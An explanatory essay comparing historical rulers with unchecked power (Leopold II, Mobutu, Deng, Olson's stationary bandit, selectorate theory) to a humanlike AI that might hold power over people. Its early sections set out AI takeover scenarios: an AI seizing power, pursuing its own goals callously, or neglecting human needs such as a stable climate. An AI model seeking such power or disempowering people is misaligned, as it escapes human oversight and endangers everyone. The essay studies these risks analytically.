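# How rulers with unchecked power have treated their subjects, and what that suggests about humanlike AI

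## What does it mean to compare a humanlike AI with an unchecked ruler?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than people at nearly every task. Researchers who study the risks of AI ask what would happen to people if such a system held unchecked power over them, meaning that no person, institution or rival could block its actions, punish it or remove it from power. This has never happened, but some kings, emperors and dictators have come some way towards holding such power, and some writers on AI treat their history as evidence about the future.

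Comparing an AI with an unchecked ruler seems most apt when the AI is humanlike, meaning that its motives derive from human ones, for instance because its developers trained it on human writing. Such an AI might have something like ambition, vanity, loyalty or pity, and there is a long record of what rulers with those motives do when little constrains them. Political scientists have theories of why some rulers feed and school their subjects while others starve them. Historians and economists have compared reigns, and psychologists have run experiments on how holding power affects people. How much of this applies to an AI depends on what kind of inference the comparison is.

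### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters judge similar enough to a new case to help predict its outcome. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, illustrates the idea with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member estimated how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40 percent had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

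The members made their first guesses from an inside view, by picturing how their own project would go. The expert's second answer came from an outside view, in which a forecaster sets aside the details of the case and looks at how similar cases turned out. In Flyvbjerg's procedure for doing this, the forecaster picks a class of cases broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the cases to be truly comparable, finds the distribution of outcomes within it, and places the new case in that distribution. For AI, this would mean collecting rulers who faced little restraint, working out what share of them harmed, helped or ignored their subjects, and starting from those shares before asking what is different about a machine.

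Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast from precedent may miss an unprecedented outcome, and that the right class of past cases is harder to choose when the new case involves an unfamiliar technology. Both weaknesses matter for rule by a superintelligence, which would involve such a technology and might well be unprecedented. The record of rulers can therefore give little more than a starting point.

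Choosing a class is awkward even in ordinary life. Kahneman's team was a curriculum team, a committee of academics and an Israeli education project, and the share of projects that finish on time would probably differ between these classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, including the subjectivist one, which treats a probability as a personal degree of belief. So even someone with only a hunch about AI rulers has to decide what to compare an AI ruler with.

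A superintelligence in charge of people would fit the class of unchecked rulers, but it would also fit the class of people who keep animals or the class of better-equipped conquerors. *Precedents for the unprecedented* places it in the last of these, alongside the Normans in England and the European powers in Africa. Even among rulers, a king who lives off his farmers' taxes may treat people differently from a president who lives off oil, for reasons that matter a good deal for AI. There is no rule for choosing the right class, but a forecaster can at least state which features rulers and AI systems are supposed to share, and then check whether those features explain how rulers behaved.

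### The argument behind the comparison

Written out, the comparison is an argument with three premises:

1. The AI has motives derived from human ones.
2. It holds power over people that nobody can check.
3. Humans who held such power show how such motives behave.

If all of these hold, then the way rulers treated their subjects is evidence of how the AI would treat people.

The first premise is a supposition, and researchers disagree about it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a reason to accept it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Dangerous conduct would then come from traits that people already recognise. They list ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment,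 all of which would be familiar to a biographer of dictators. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they think it could become less useful as developers do more of the later training.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, doubts that a superintelligence would keep human motives. He grants that a system that imitates people is not ruthless by default, since the people it imitates are not. But he argues that a system that goes far beyond anything people have done must search for whatever actions achieve its goals, and that by default such a search leads to callous indifference. A system that aims to make people happy might drug them by force. Even very bad rulers tended to be fond of somebody, so if Byrnes is right, the history of rulers is a poor guide to superintelligence and probably too comforting.

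The second premise is a condition, so we can ask what would follow if an AI gained such power even if we don't think that likely.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which combines a claim about the past with a claim about transfer. The claim about the past is that some humans held power nobody could check. Strictly speaking, none did, since even the most absolute king aged and could be killed by his own guards. A ruler who faces no check today may also still fear losing power later, so unchecked power is not necessarily secure. The historical record consists largely of rulers with that fear, and it may mislead us about a ruler without it. One side of a 2026 debate among AI writers held that such a ruler might be kinder. The claim about transfer is that a motive that made a human ruler cruel or generous would have the same effect in a machine. That could be false even if the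 motive itself came from people.

### A human with an AI, or an AI alone

"AI dictatorship" can mean that a person or small group rules through an AI that follows orders, or that the AI rules by its own motives and takes orders from nobody. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses the word "takeover" only for cases where AI systems themselves seize power and disempower humanity in the process.

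If the ruler is human, the first premise needs no theory of machine learning, because the ruler's motives are a person's. Biographies of dictators, comparisons of good and bad reigns, and experiments that give people power over others are all direct evidence about this case. AI changes the ruler's circumstances, because past rulers needed soldiers, clerks and workers who could desert or deliberately work slowly, and an obedient AI could do all of their work. The most relevant precedents are therefore the rulers who needed their subjects least.

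The same biographies and experiments are evidence about an AI ruler only to the extent that the first premise holds, and a reader persuaded by Byrnes should give them little weight. Experiments on AI models are closer to the case of an AI ruler, although the models are not superintelligences and the power at stake is small or make-believe. For the human ruler, those experiments matter mainly as evidence of whether the AI would keep obeying. Theories about incentives apply to both cases, because a human or AI ruler who depends on workers has a reason to keep them alive and fit, even if the ruler is cruel.

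The two futures also differ in whether humanity keeps any influence over civilisation. Bales defines disenfranchisement as humans no longer having influence over the shape of civilisation, and by that definition a single human dictator's whims still count as human influence. So a dictator with an obedient AI would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, even though nearly everyone alive would lose their say over the future.

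### What AI power does to people

Bales argues that people would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained vast power, because reasoning from one to the other changes the meaning of "power" partway through. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is about power-to, the capacity to get things done. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. One party can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it, as when a researcher who cures cancer grows rich while patients grow healthy. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. It is always exercised over someone, but it can be benign; a coach drilling a willing team is an example.

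An AI's gain becomes people's loss only if further conditions hold, and the loss can take several forms. Besides disenfranchisement, Bales describes domination, in which someone holds illegitimate power over people, and incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build a decent daily life, such as food, shelter and friendships. One can happen without the others. Bales imagines people keeping control of most of the Earth and flourishing there while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then be disenfranchised, with no say in most of what happens, but not dominated or incapacitated.

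Bales finds two reasons an AI might rule people. Their labour could be useful to it, and they could threaten it. Both reasons apply only if the AI's abilities fall within what he calls a Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak cannot rule anyone, and one that is strong enough has little to gain from human work and little to fear from human anger. Even inside the zone, an AI would choose force only where force worked better than trade, and nations often find that war takes more resources than trade. Emperors taxed and conscripted people because they needed grain and soldiers, and a superintelligence without such needs might have no use for subjects.

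People could also lose out through competition for resources, even if an AI never gave them orders. The risk depends largely on the scope of the AI's goals. A system advising on one stock trade within the next minute would need few resources, but one built to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or scale, might keep acquiring land, energy and materials until people had too little left to live on. Bales considers the arguments that AI would have such unlimited goals speculative and leaves the question open.

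He also assumes, for the sake of his analysis, that the AI's goals include no regard for human flourishing. But a humanlike AI might have some regard for people, or some spite towards them. The history of rulers is useful here because it shows what people with great power did when they had mixed feelings about their subjects.

### Tyrants, patrons and neglectful sovereigns

Rulers, whether human or not, differ in what they take from their subjects, what they give them, and which decisions they keep for themselves.

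A tyrant deliberately harms his subjects to keep power, extract wealth, advance an ideology or get pleasure. He takes whatever serves those ends, including his subjects' lives, gives them only what helps him keep taking, and decides what they may do. For example, a king might burn a village that was late with its grain so that the next village delivers its grain on time.

A patron may take little from his subjects and spend a great deal on their welfare, but he keeps every decision for himself. A prince might build a free hospital in every town, for example, without letting any town choose where it stands. His subjects could live very well and still have no franchise, in Bales's terms. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, holds that the ability to control people is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. On that view, the prince's subjects would be dominated too, because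 he could close the hospitals tomorrow and they could not stop him.

A neglectful sovereign doesn't try to harm his subjects, but he spends nothing on them either. He takes what his projects require and makes decisions with those projects in mind, so any harm or benefit to his subjects is a side effect. If an emperor diverts a river to fill the lakes of a new palace, for example, the farms downstream dry out, while a town beside the new canal does well.

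Tyranny and neglect can kill equally many people. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the ruler would have done the same thing if the land had been empty. An emperor who moves a river, killing the people who live there, is neglectful if he would have moved it anyway. A king who burns a village to punish its people is a tyrant, because without them he would have had no reason to act. A death that the ruler foresaw can still count as neglect if it served none of his purposes. The labels describe how a ruler treats a particular group at a particular time, so one ruler can be a patron to his capital and a tyrant to a distant province.

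Under a human ruler, neglect could often be a mild alternative to tyranny, but under a superintelligence it might not be. An emperor could ruin a valley but not the whole atmosphere, and he had to breathe the air himself. A superintelligence might be able to ruin the atmosphere and have no need to breathe it. People need clean air, water and a stable climate, and *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* raises the possibility that these could interfere with the system's best functioning, so that it endangered people without meaning to harm them. Bales quotes a starker version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the AI neither hates nor loves people but has other uses for their atoms. Such an AI would have to want almost unlimited resources, and Bales points out that nobody has shown AI systems will. Ruining the climate would take much less, perhaps only enough industry running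 at temperatures that suit machines. A person who ruled through an obedient AI would normally have a selfish reason to stop it in time, but an AI that ruled alone would stop only if it cared about people at least a little or still needed them.

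## How does a ruler's need for supporters shape the treatment of subjects?

Every human ruler so far has needed helpers. Somebody has to guard the palace, collect the taxes and arrest the plotters, and anyone who does these jobs can also desert or back a rival. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built selectorate theory on this need in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. They argue that rulers who need many supporters tend to govern in ways that help everybody, while rulers who need only a few tend to buy the loyalty of those few and neglect the rest.

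In the Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the transcript of a talk at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate the claim with King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled two countries at once and behaved differently in each. In Belgium, where he had to work with several parties, he promoted early laws against child labour and for women's rights. In the Congo, which he ran as a private possession, he depended on the Force Publique, a small armed force under European officers. He told his agents how much ivory, and later rubber, he wanted, and left the methods to them. The agents cut off people's hands and killed on an enormous scale, and Leopold became very rich.

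Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character alone cannot explain why he treated their people so differently. Racism might explain it, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reply that Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator of the late twentieth century, governed the Congo in exactly the same way. Their comparison seems only half right. Mobutu stole on a vast scale, but his regime killed far fewer people than Leopold's did, so dependence on a few armed men may explain the theft better than the killing.

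### Who chooses the ruler and who keeps him there

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, describe a country's politics by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some say, however small, in who rules. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the ruler in power. When King Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted, by their count, of 197 barons and the pope, who were to choose his successor. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to political prominence, so the selectorate was close to the whole electorate, but the coalition stayed small. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage, but Hussein needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

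Juntas and old monarchies usually have a small coalition and a small selectorate. Dictatorships with rigged elections have a small coalition and a very large selectorate, and in most democracies both groups are large.

Rulers can win support by providing private goods or public goods. Private goods go only to members of the ruler's coalition and include cash, business privileges, permission to take bribes and protection from the law. Public goods, such as clean water, fair courts and safety from invasion, reach everyone, including people with no say in politics. How well people outside the coalition live therefore depends on how much of the ruler's spending goes to public goods.

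### Why a few supporters come cheap

A ruler always has rivals who want his job. They try to win over some of his supporters, so he has to offer those supporters at least as much as they could expect from changing sides. The ruler has an advantage because his supporters already belong to his coalition and can expect their rewards to continue. A rival can promise generous rewards too, but he can't credibly promise them to anyone in particular, because once in power he will choose the coalition that suits him and may leave out people who helped him get there.

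*Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, contains a simple model of a contest between a ruler and a rival. Each needs W supporters from a selectorate of S people, and the government's revenue is R. The model assumes here that public goods cost so much that neither man offers any. The rival can promise R/W to each member of his future coalition, but if he wins, every member of the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of a place in it. To a supporter who is thinking of defecting, the promise is therefore worth (W/S) × (R/W), or R/S. The ruler has to match R/S for each of his W supporters, so he spends a share W/S of his revenue. With 10 supporters drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, he would spend 1 percent and keep the rest.

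A ruler who needs only a few supporters from a large pool of candidates (a low W/S) can therefore keep their loyalty cheaply. This also gives a dictator a reason to hold sham elections. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a leader who cared only about staying in office would choose universal suffrage with rigged results, since this gives him a small coalition and a huge pool of possible replacements, and his supporters know how easily he could replace them.

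The size of the coalition also affects what the ruler buys. A ruler has to bribe each supporter separately, but a road costs the same however many of them drive on it. So as the coalition grows, public goods become the cheaper way to please its members, and people outside the coalition can use the road too.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 2,000 to spend on private payments to supporters and on public goods, which cost 10 per unit. Each supporter's benefit is g + 2√x, where g is his private payment and x is the number of units of public goods. Other subjects get only the 2√x. The square root means that the first hospital does more good than the fiftieth.

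If the ruler puts another 10 into private payments, each supporter gains 10/W. If he spends it on one more unit of public goods, each supporter gains about 1/√x. He gets the most loyalty for his money by buying public goods until these two gains are equal, which happens when x = W²/100. With 10 supporters, he buys one unit and has 1,990 left, or 199 for each supporter. With 100 supporters, he spends half of the budget on 100 units and pays each supporter 10. With 1,000 supporters, the formula gives far more public goods than he can afford, so he spends the whole budget on 200 units. He stops making private payments once he needs more than about 141 supporters.

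The ruler has to spend only enough of the budget to beat his rival. If the selectorate has 10,000 members, a rival's promise of private payments is worth almost nothing to any one of them, so the rival does best by promising 200 units of public goods, which are worth 28.3 to each person. The ruler has to give each of his own supporters only slightly more value than that.

| Supporters needed (W) | Public goods bought (x) | Payment to each supporter if the ruler spends everything | Smallest payment that beats the rival | Left over for the ruler | Benefit to an outsider |
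|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 199 | 26.3 | 1,727 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 8.3 | 172 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.3 |

The ruler with ten supporters keeps about 86 percent of the budget, while the ruler with a thousand keeps none of it. An outsider is fourteen times better off under the large coalition than under the smallest one, even though the ruler feels the same about outsiders in every case.

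The size of the selectorate also affects how much the ruler keeps. If the ten supporters came from a junta's selectorate of 20, each would have an even chance of a place in the rival's coalition. The rival's best offer would be worth 102 to each supporter, and the ruler would have to pay them about 100 each to match it. He would keep 990 instead of 1,727, with the difference going to the ten supporters. Outsiders would still get 2.

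These numbers are made up, and others would move the turning points.

### What the theory assumes about rulers

The theory assumes little about rulers' character except that they want to keep power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call civic-mindedness "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful public policy. If a kind ruler with ten backers spent the budget on schools, a rival could win those backers by offering them more. Even a selfish ruler would build the schools if he needed a million backers.

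Smith and Bueno de Mesquita assume that leaders want to stay in power, because a leader has to keep power to do whatever he wants with it. When asked at the Growth Lab why leaders ever step down, one of the speakers also described a student who doubted that leaders are so keen on power. The student went through hundreds of departures, looking for leaders who had left without an obvious reason such as likely defeat or real illness. He found four, one of whom went on to a top post in the European Union and another to run one of the world's biggest companies. This is weaker evidence for the assumption, since it is only an anecdote about a master's thesis.

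That defence would also apply to an AI, because staying in power, like having money or energy, helps with almost any goal. A superintelligence that ruled through human officials and soldiers would have a reason to keep them loyal, whether or not its motives came from people. A person who ruled through an obedient AI could stay in power with a very small coalition.

### The statistical tests

The 2003 book used data from many countries to test whether those with larger coalitions had higher incomes, longer lives and less corruption, among other outcomes. It used regressions, which estimate how an outcome changes with one factor while others stay fixed. Nobody has a list of the people who keep each ruler in power, so the book scored W from existing data on regimes. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes the scoring. A country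 got one point if its regime was not military, one if its chief executive had neither inherited the job nor won a rigged vote, one if recruitment to the job was open, and one if it had competitive parties. The total was divided by four, so W had only five possible values between 0 and 1, and S had only three. A coalition is by definition part of the selectorate, so W should never exceed S, but Bormann and colleagues found that it did in 1,513 of 12,459 observations.

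The theory's worst problem was that a score made from open recruitment and competitive parties closely resembles a score for democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) puts the correlation between the two at 0.8. Democracies might treat people well for reasons unrelated to coalition size, so *The Logic of Political Survival* tried to hold democracy fixed by replacing each country's democracy score with only the part that W and S could not account for. As a result, everything that coalition size and democracy had in common counted as an effect of coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this produces the same omitted-variable bias as leaving democracy out of the regression.

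Clarke and Stone then put the real democracy scores back. Of the 70 estimated effects of coalition size in the book's two central chapters, 28 lost their statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The faulty method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the book estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy compared with the smallest, which they found was more than four times too large. The book also estimated that governments with the largest coalitions spent 2.3 percentage points of GDP more than those with the smallest, but the corrected estimate was 4.5 points less.

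Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method and reported new tests that avoid it. With other elements of democracy held fixed, W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, W explained more of the differences between countries than those other elements did.

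The dispute matters here because a dictator or an AI might depend on many people without ever holding an election. If the benefits come from a free press or independent courts, a large coalition without them might do little for anyone outside it. One way to check is to compare dictatorships with each other. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a finer measure of coalition size (W) from V-Dem, a project that collects experts' ratings of political institutions. Across 30 measures of government policy, it generally fitted the data better than eight standard indicators of regime type, both among nondemocracies alone and among all countries.

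*Political Life Cycles* (2026), by Melnick and two of the theory's founders, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, uses this measure in a larger study of 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. It follows each country over time, so lasting national traits such as geography cannot produce the result. A rise in the coalition score from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile, went with an increase of about two-fifths of a standard deviation in public goods and 1.2 standard deviations in freedom of assembly.

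The result for assembly is less impressive than it looks, because a government that needs many people's support almost has to let them meet. The public goods result is more informative. It uses an expert rating of how equally people from different political groups can use public services, though Melnick and colleagues admit that a country that gave everybody very little could still score well. Needing more supporters probably does push rulers to provide public goods more broadly, but the strength of the effect is much less certain, and the people who proposed the theory produced most of the favourable results.

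### Hong Kong and Singapore

In most countries, the size of the coalition changes alongside other political changes that could themselves alter how the government treats people. Hong Kong in 1997 is a rare case in which outsiders changed the rules. Wong (2017), in *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes*, estimates that the British governor had a selectorate of fewer than 20 officials and politicians and needed the support of fewer than ten. After Britain handed the city to China, an Election Committee chose its leader. By 2012 the committee had 1,200 members, so a candidate needed about 600 votes. The coalition had grown many times over but was still about half of the selectorate. Wong compares the city with Singapore, where the rules stayed the same and he counts a coalition of 1.2 million out of 2.4 million voters.

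Between 1992–96 and 1997–2001, Hong Kong's spending rose from 3.0 to 3.9 percent of GDP on education, from 1.2 to 2.1 percent on social welfare, and from 2.0 to 2.4 percent on health. Over the same years, Singapore's spending on education and welfare fell slightly as a share of GDP, and its health spending did not change. Corruption ratings changed in similar ways in the two cities. Wong suggests that private rewards may depend on the share of potential supporters a ruler needs (W/S), which had not changed, while public goods depend on the number needed (W).

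This fits the theory, but two cities are too few for a statistical test, and the Asian financial crisis began in the year of the handover. The levels of spending also fit the theory poorly. In the early 1990s Hong Kong's government, with a coalition of under ten, spent 17 percent of GDP, while Singapore's, with a coalition of over a million, spent 9 percent. Some of the gap arises because Singaporeans pay for much of their housing, health care and retirement through compulsory savings. The size of Singapore's coalition is also doubtful, because the same party has governed since independence, and Wong concedes that one could make a solid case that its leader answers only to the party's executive committee. In that case Singapore's coalition would be tiny, and the theory would not explain its schools and hospitals.

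Public housing in Hong Kong followed a different course from the other services. The first leader after the handover planned a lot of it, and spending rose from 1.9 to 2.8 percent of GDP. The coalition had grown, but its new members included property developers, who had seats on the Election Committee and made money from expensive housing. They opposed the plan, the government dropped it, and by 2007–11 housing spending was down to 1.0 percent.

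### Rewards that leave outsiders out

In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue that the link between large coalitions and public goods rests on "a few peculiar modeling choices" that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. They show that without those choices, leaders of more inclusive regimes will not necessarily rely on public goods. These leaders may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit everyone in a group and nobody outside it, such as a clinic that treats only members of the ruling party.

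A ruler's need for many supporters helps everyone else only if it is difficult or expensive to exclude non-supporters from the benefits. The ruler in the numerical example could buy only payments to individuals or goods for the whole country. Suppose he could also build clinics for his 1,000 supporters alone, at 5 a unit instead of 10. The same budget would then buy them 400 units instead of 200. Each supporter's benefit would rise from 28.3 to 40, and an outsider's would fall to zero.

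Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledged at the Growth Lab that leaders do provide club goods, which benefit only a particular group, where people vote in blocs. Their main example was India, where a village head or local patron can deliver many votes at once. Politicians there need to please the patrons more than the voters, so the true coalition is smaller than the election results suggest. However, Melnick and colleagues found that access to public services depended less on political group where coalitions were larger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rulers usually restricted benefits to their supporters. An AI that kept track of every person might find it much easier to restrict benefits this way than any government has.

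### Small coalitions in East Asia

Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, raise a broader objection, that governments with coalitions of similar size have produced very different results. Taiwan under the Nationalist Party and South Korea under its generals shut most people out of politics for decades. Yet their governments invested in mass education and health care, and their economies were among the fastest-growing in the world. The Communist rulers of China and North Korea had coalitions of roughly the same size. North Korea kept pace with the South at first, then went into a long decline from the late 1970s and suffered famine. In China, Mao Zedong's policies failed disastrously. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao's death, made the country much richer under the same party, with little change in the number of people at the top.

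Hanson and Gallagher think that the makeup of a ruler's coalition mattered more than its size. Rulers in Taiwan and South Korea had to take account of private firms, and export-led growth required stable prices and an educated, healthy workforce. In China, Deng built support among provincial officials who gained from his reforms, and the party began to judge local officials by growth and foreign investment. North Korea's leaders depended on relatives, party officials and the army, who lived well under the existing system and had little reason to change it. Selectorate theory leaves out these differences because its model assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same mix of goods.

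Their other complaint is that the original model lets the ruler ignore people with no say at all, even though those people can revolt. Governments often deal with the threat by combining benefits and force. Chinese state firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001. When workers went on strike, they often got their back wages and pensions, while the police arrested the organisers.

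Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolts to their model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. A ruler facing a revolt can calm people with more public goods, or he can restrict freedoms, such as assembly and information, that would help them organise. His choice depends partly on where his revenue comes from. Smith (2022) describes a related prediction, that leaders who mainly fear an uprising will enlarge their coalitions and leaders who mainly fear a coup will shrink them. Hanson and Gallagher find the revised model inadequate because it still treats welfare and political freedom as things rulers provide or withhold together. East Asian rulers supplied schools and clinics for decades while withholding political freedom.

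The moderator at the Growth Lab asked Bueno de Mesquita and Smith about the Asian cases. They answered that a ruler with a small coalition has wide discretion, so results vary widely between rulers. Deng and Mao both chose policies that kept them in power, but Deng's enriched the country, and many millions of people died under Mao's. In the researchers' data, coalition size had no significant effect on average growth, but growth changed much more when small-coalition countries changed leaders than when other countries did.

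This reply fits the facts, but it greatly limits what we can infer from the size of a ruler's coalition. If a small coalition is compatible with rule as different as Mao's and Deng's, then when a ruler needs few supporters, we can infer only that nobody is making him treat people well, though he may still do so.

### What the ruler does with the rest

This discretion comes largely from money. The ruler with ten supporters had 1,727 left after paying them, and he could do whatever he liked with it. In the University of Chicago model, the unspent budget counts as part of the ruler's gain from office. Melnick and colleagues likewise assume that a leader values staying in power, having money left over and being among friends. The mathematics is the same whether the leader puts the money into a Swiss bank account, an irrigation scheme or a war.

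The surplus also tends to grow over a reign. A new ruler doesn't yet know whom he can trust, and his backers know he may soon replace them. Kim Jong-un ousted the uncle who had helped bring him to power in North Korea, and Fidel Castro parted with six of his 21 original ministers within two years. New backers want generous payment now because they can't count on any later. Those who survive the first purges can expect years of further rewards, so they settle for less and become readier to put down a revolt.

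Melnick and colleagues found, as they expected, that leaders provided less the longer they stayed in power, although the effect was weak. Between a leader's first and tenth years, the total of public goods, private goods and freedom of assembly fell by about 13 percent of a standard deviation. The increase in coalition size from 0.4 to 0.8 raised the same total by about one standard deviation. Torture also became more common the longer a leader stayed. When they compared leaders only with their own earlier years, only the results for torture and freedom of assembly remained significant. In this theory, a ruler provides for people because he fears losing power, so he provides less as he becomes safer.

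At the Growth Lab, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith sorted rulers with large surpluses by what they did with the money. They classed some as thieves, such as Mobutu and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines. Others were civic-minded with good ideas, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng, or civic-minded with bad ideas, such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana. They said people tend to pick out the successes afterwards and conclude that dictatorship isn't so bad.

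A civic-minded dictator is a patron, at least in intention, even if his ideas are bad. A thief is a tyrant if he harms people to get the money, and merely neglectful if he doesn't. The theory explains least about rulers who spend their surplus on hurting people. In the basic model, a ruler neglects outsiders because they are not worth paying, and he gains nothing from their suffering, so cruelty for pleasure or ideology has to come from his own character. The fewer supporters he needs, the more of the budget he can spend as he likes, and a ruler who needed none could spend all of it that way. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith did not estimate how many rulers with large surpluses have been thieves and how many patrons.

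## What happens when a ruler no longer needs the subjects' work?

Selectorate theory takes the ruler's budget as given and explains how he divides it. For most of history, the wealth behind that budget came from the work of his subjects. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes used this dependence as an argument for monarchy. He reasoned that "no king can be rich, nor glorious, nor secure" if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight, so a king has to look after them to serve his own interests.

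Three centuries later, a monarchist in a poor Italian village also argued that the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) thought the villager was half right. A king has a reason to keep his property productive, but that property in effect includes everybody's labour, and he has just as good a reason to charge the highest rent he can for it.

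### The stationary bandit

Olson got the idea for his theory while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since the next gang will take whatever he leaves, and people who expect to lose everything produce very little. Olson calls a ruler who taxes the same people year after year a stationary bandit. Such a ruler gains when his subjects prosper, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and stops anyone else from robbing or killing them. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

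Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, but work less when they keep less, so that a tax rate of t reduces output to 100(1 − t). The ruler then collects 100t(1 − t). A 10 percent tax brings in 9 units and a 50 percent tax brings in 25, but a 90 percent tax brings in only 9 because people have almost stopped working. Revenue peaks at a rate of 50 percent, so a ruler who wants only revenue takes half of what people produce.

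A ruler's share of output also determines how much he will spend on his subjects. If a ruler who takes half builds a road that costs 10 and adds 15 to output, he gets back 7.5 and loses money, even though the country as a whole gains. If the road adds 30, he gets back 15, so he builds it. He therefore invests only when each unit he spends adds at least two units of output. At a tax rate of t, each unit must add at least 1/t, so a ruler who takes a third needs at least three. Both rulers pass over many roads and schools that would be worth more than they cost.

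The subjects could not easily make up the difference. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire 2001) models a dictator who lets a province elect its own government, with full power to tax and spend. It shows that this government would neither tax nor spend, because the dictator's taxes are already so high that any further tax would hurt voters more than the extra services helped them. Democracy works better when it replaces the autocrat. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1996) proves that even a selfish majority takes less than an autocrat would, because its members earn their living in the economy that high taxes shrink.

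A stationary bandit also has reason to hold back only if he expects to stay in power. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 in tax each year, a ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by taxing it, while one who expects to fall within five gains more by seizing it. So Olson's ruler treats his subjects better when he is secure, whereas in selectorate theory a ruler gives less as he becomes safer. Both can be right, because Olson's argument is about the people who produce a ruler's income and selectorate theory is about the people who could remove him.

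In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao were not maximising profit. Olson partly allows for this, since he thinks dictators burden their people more by pursuing armies, prestige and territory than by building palaces. But that explains heavy taxes better than famines that killed millions of taxpayers. A ruler who needs people's work has a reason to keep them alive and productive, but some rulers have wanted other things more.

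### Income from elsewhere

A ruler who spends on his subjects gets back his share of the extra output that the spending creates. If he takes only 5 percent of what they produce, each unit he spends has to add more than twenty units of output before he gains. If he takes nothing, or if healthier and better-educated people would produce nothing more that he can use, he gets nothing back however much he spends.

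A ruler who finds oil doesn't necessarily stop needing his subjects' work. If he wanted as much money as possible, he would sell the oil, still tax the farmers at one half, and build the same roads as before. Oil weakens his motive to do so if it makes taxing the farmers seem hardly worth the trouble. It also leaves him with less to gain from educated citizens, who may challenge his rule.

A rentier state lives mainly on income from resources such as oil rather than on taxes on its people's work. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) points out that political scientists have made opposite predictions about such states. Formal models, including one by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, imply that the ruler will share the money with a small elite and neglect everyone else. Rentier state theory, which grew mostly out of studies of the Middle East, holds that he will spend it on free services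 to keep the population quiet.

Some rulers who don't depend on their subjects' work still provide for them, and others do not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had run each country since the 1970s. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Teodoro Obiang's small circle controls the oil money, the figure fell only from 263 to 109 and stayed above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Neither ruler much needed his people's taxes, so that cannot explain the difference.

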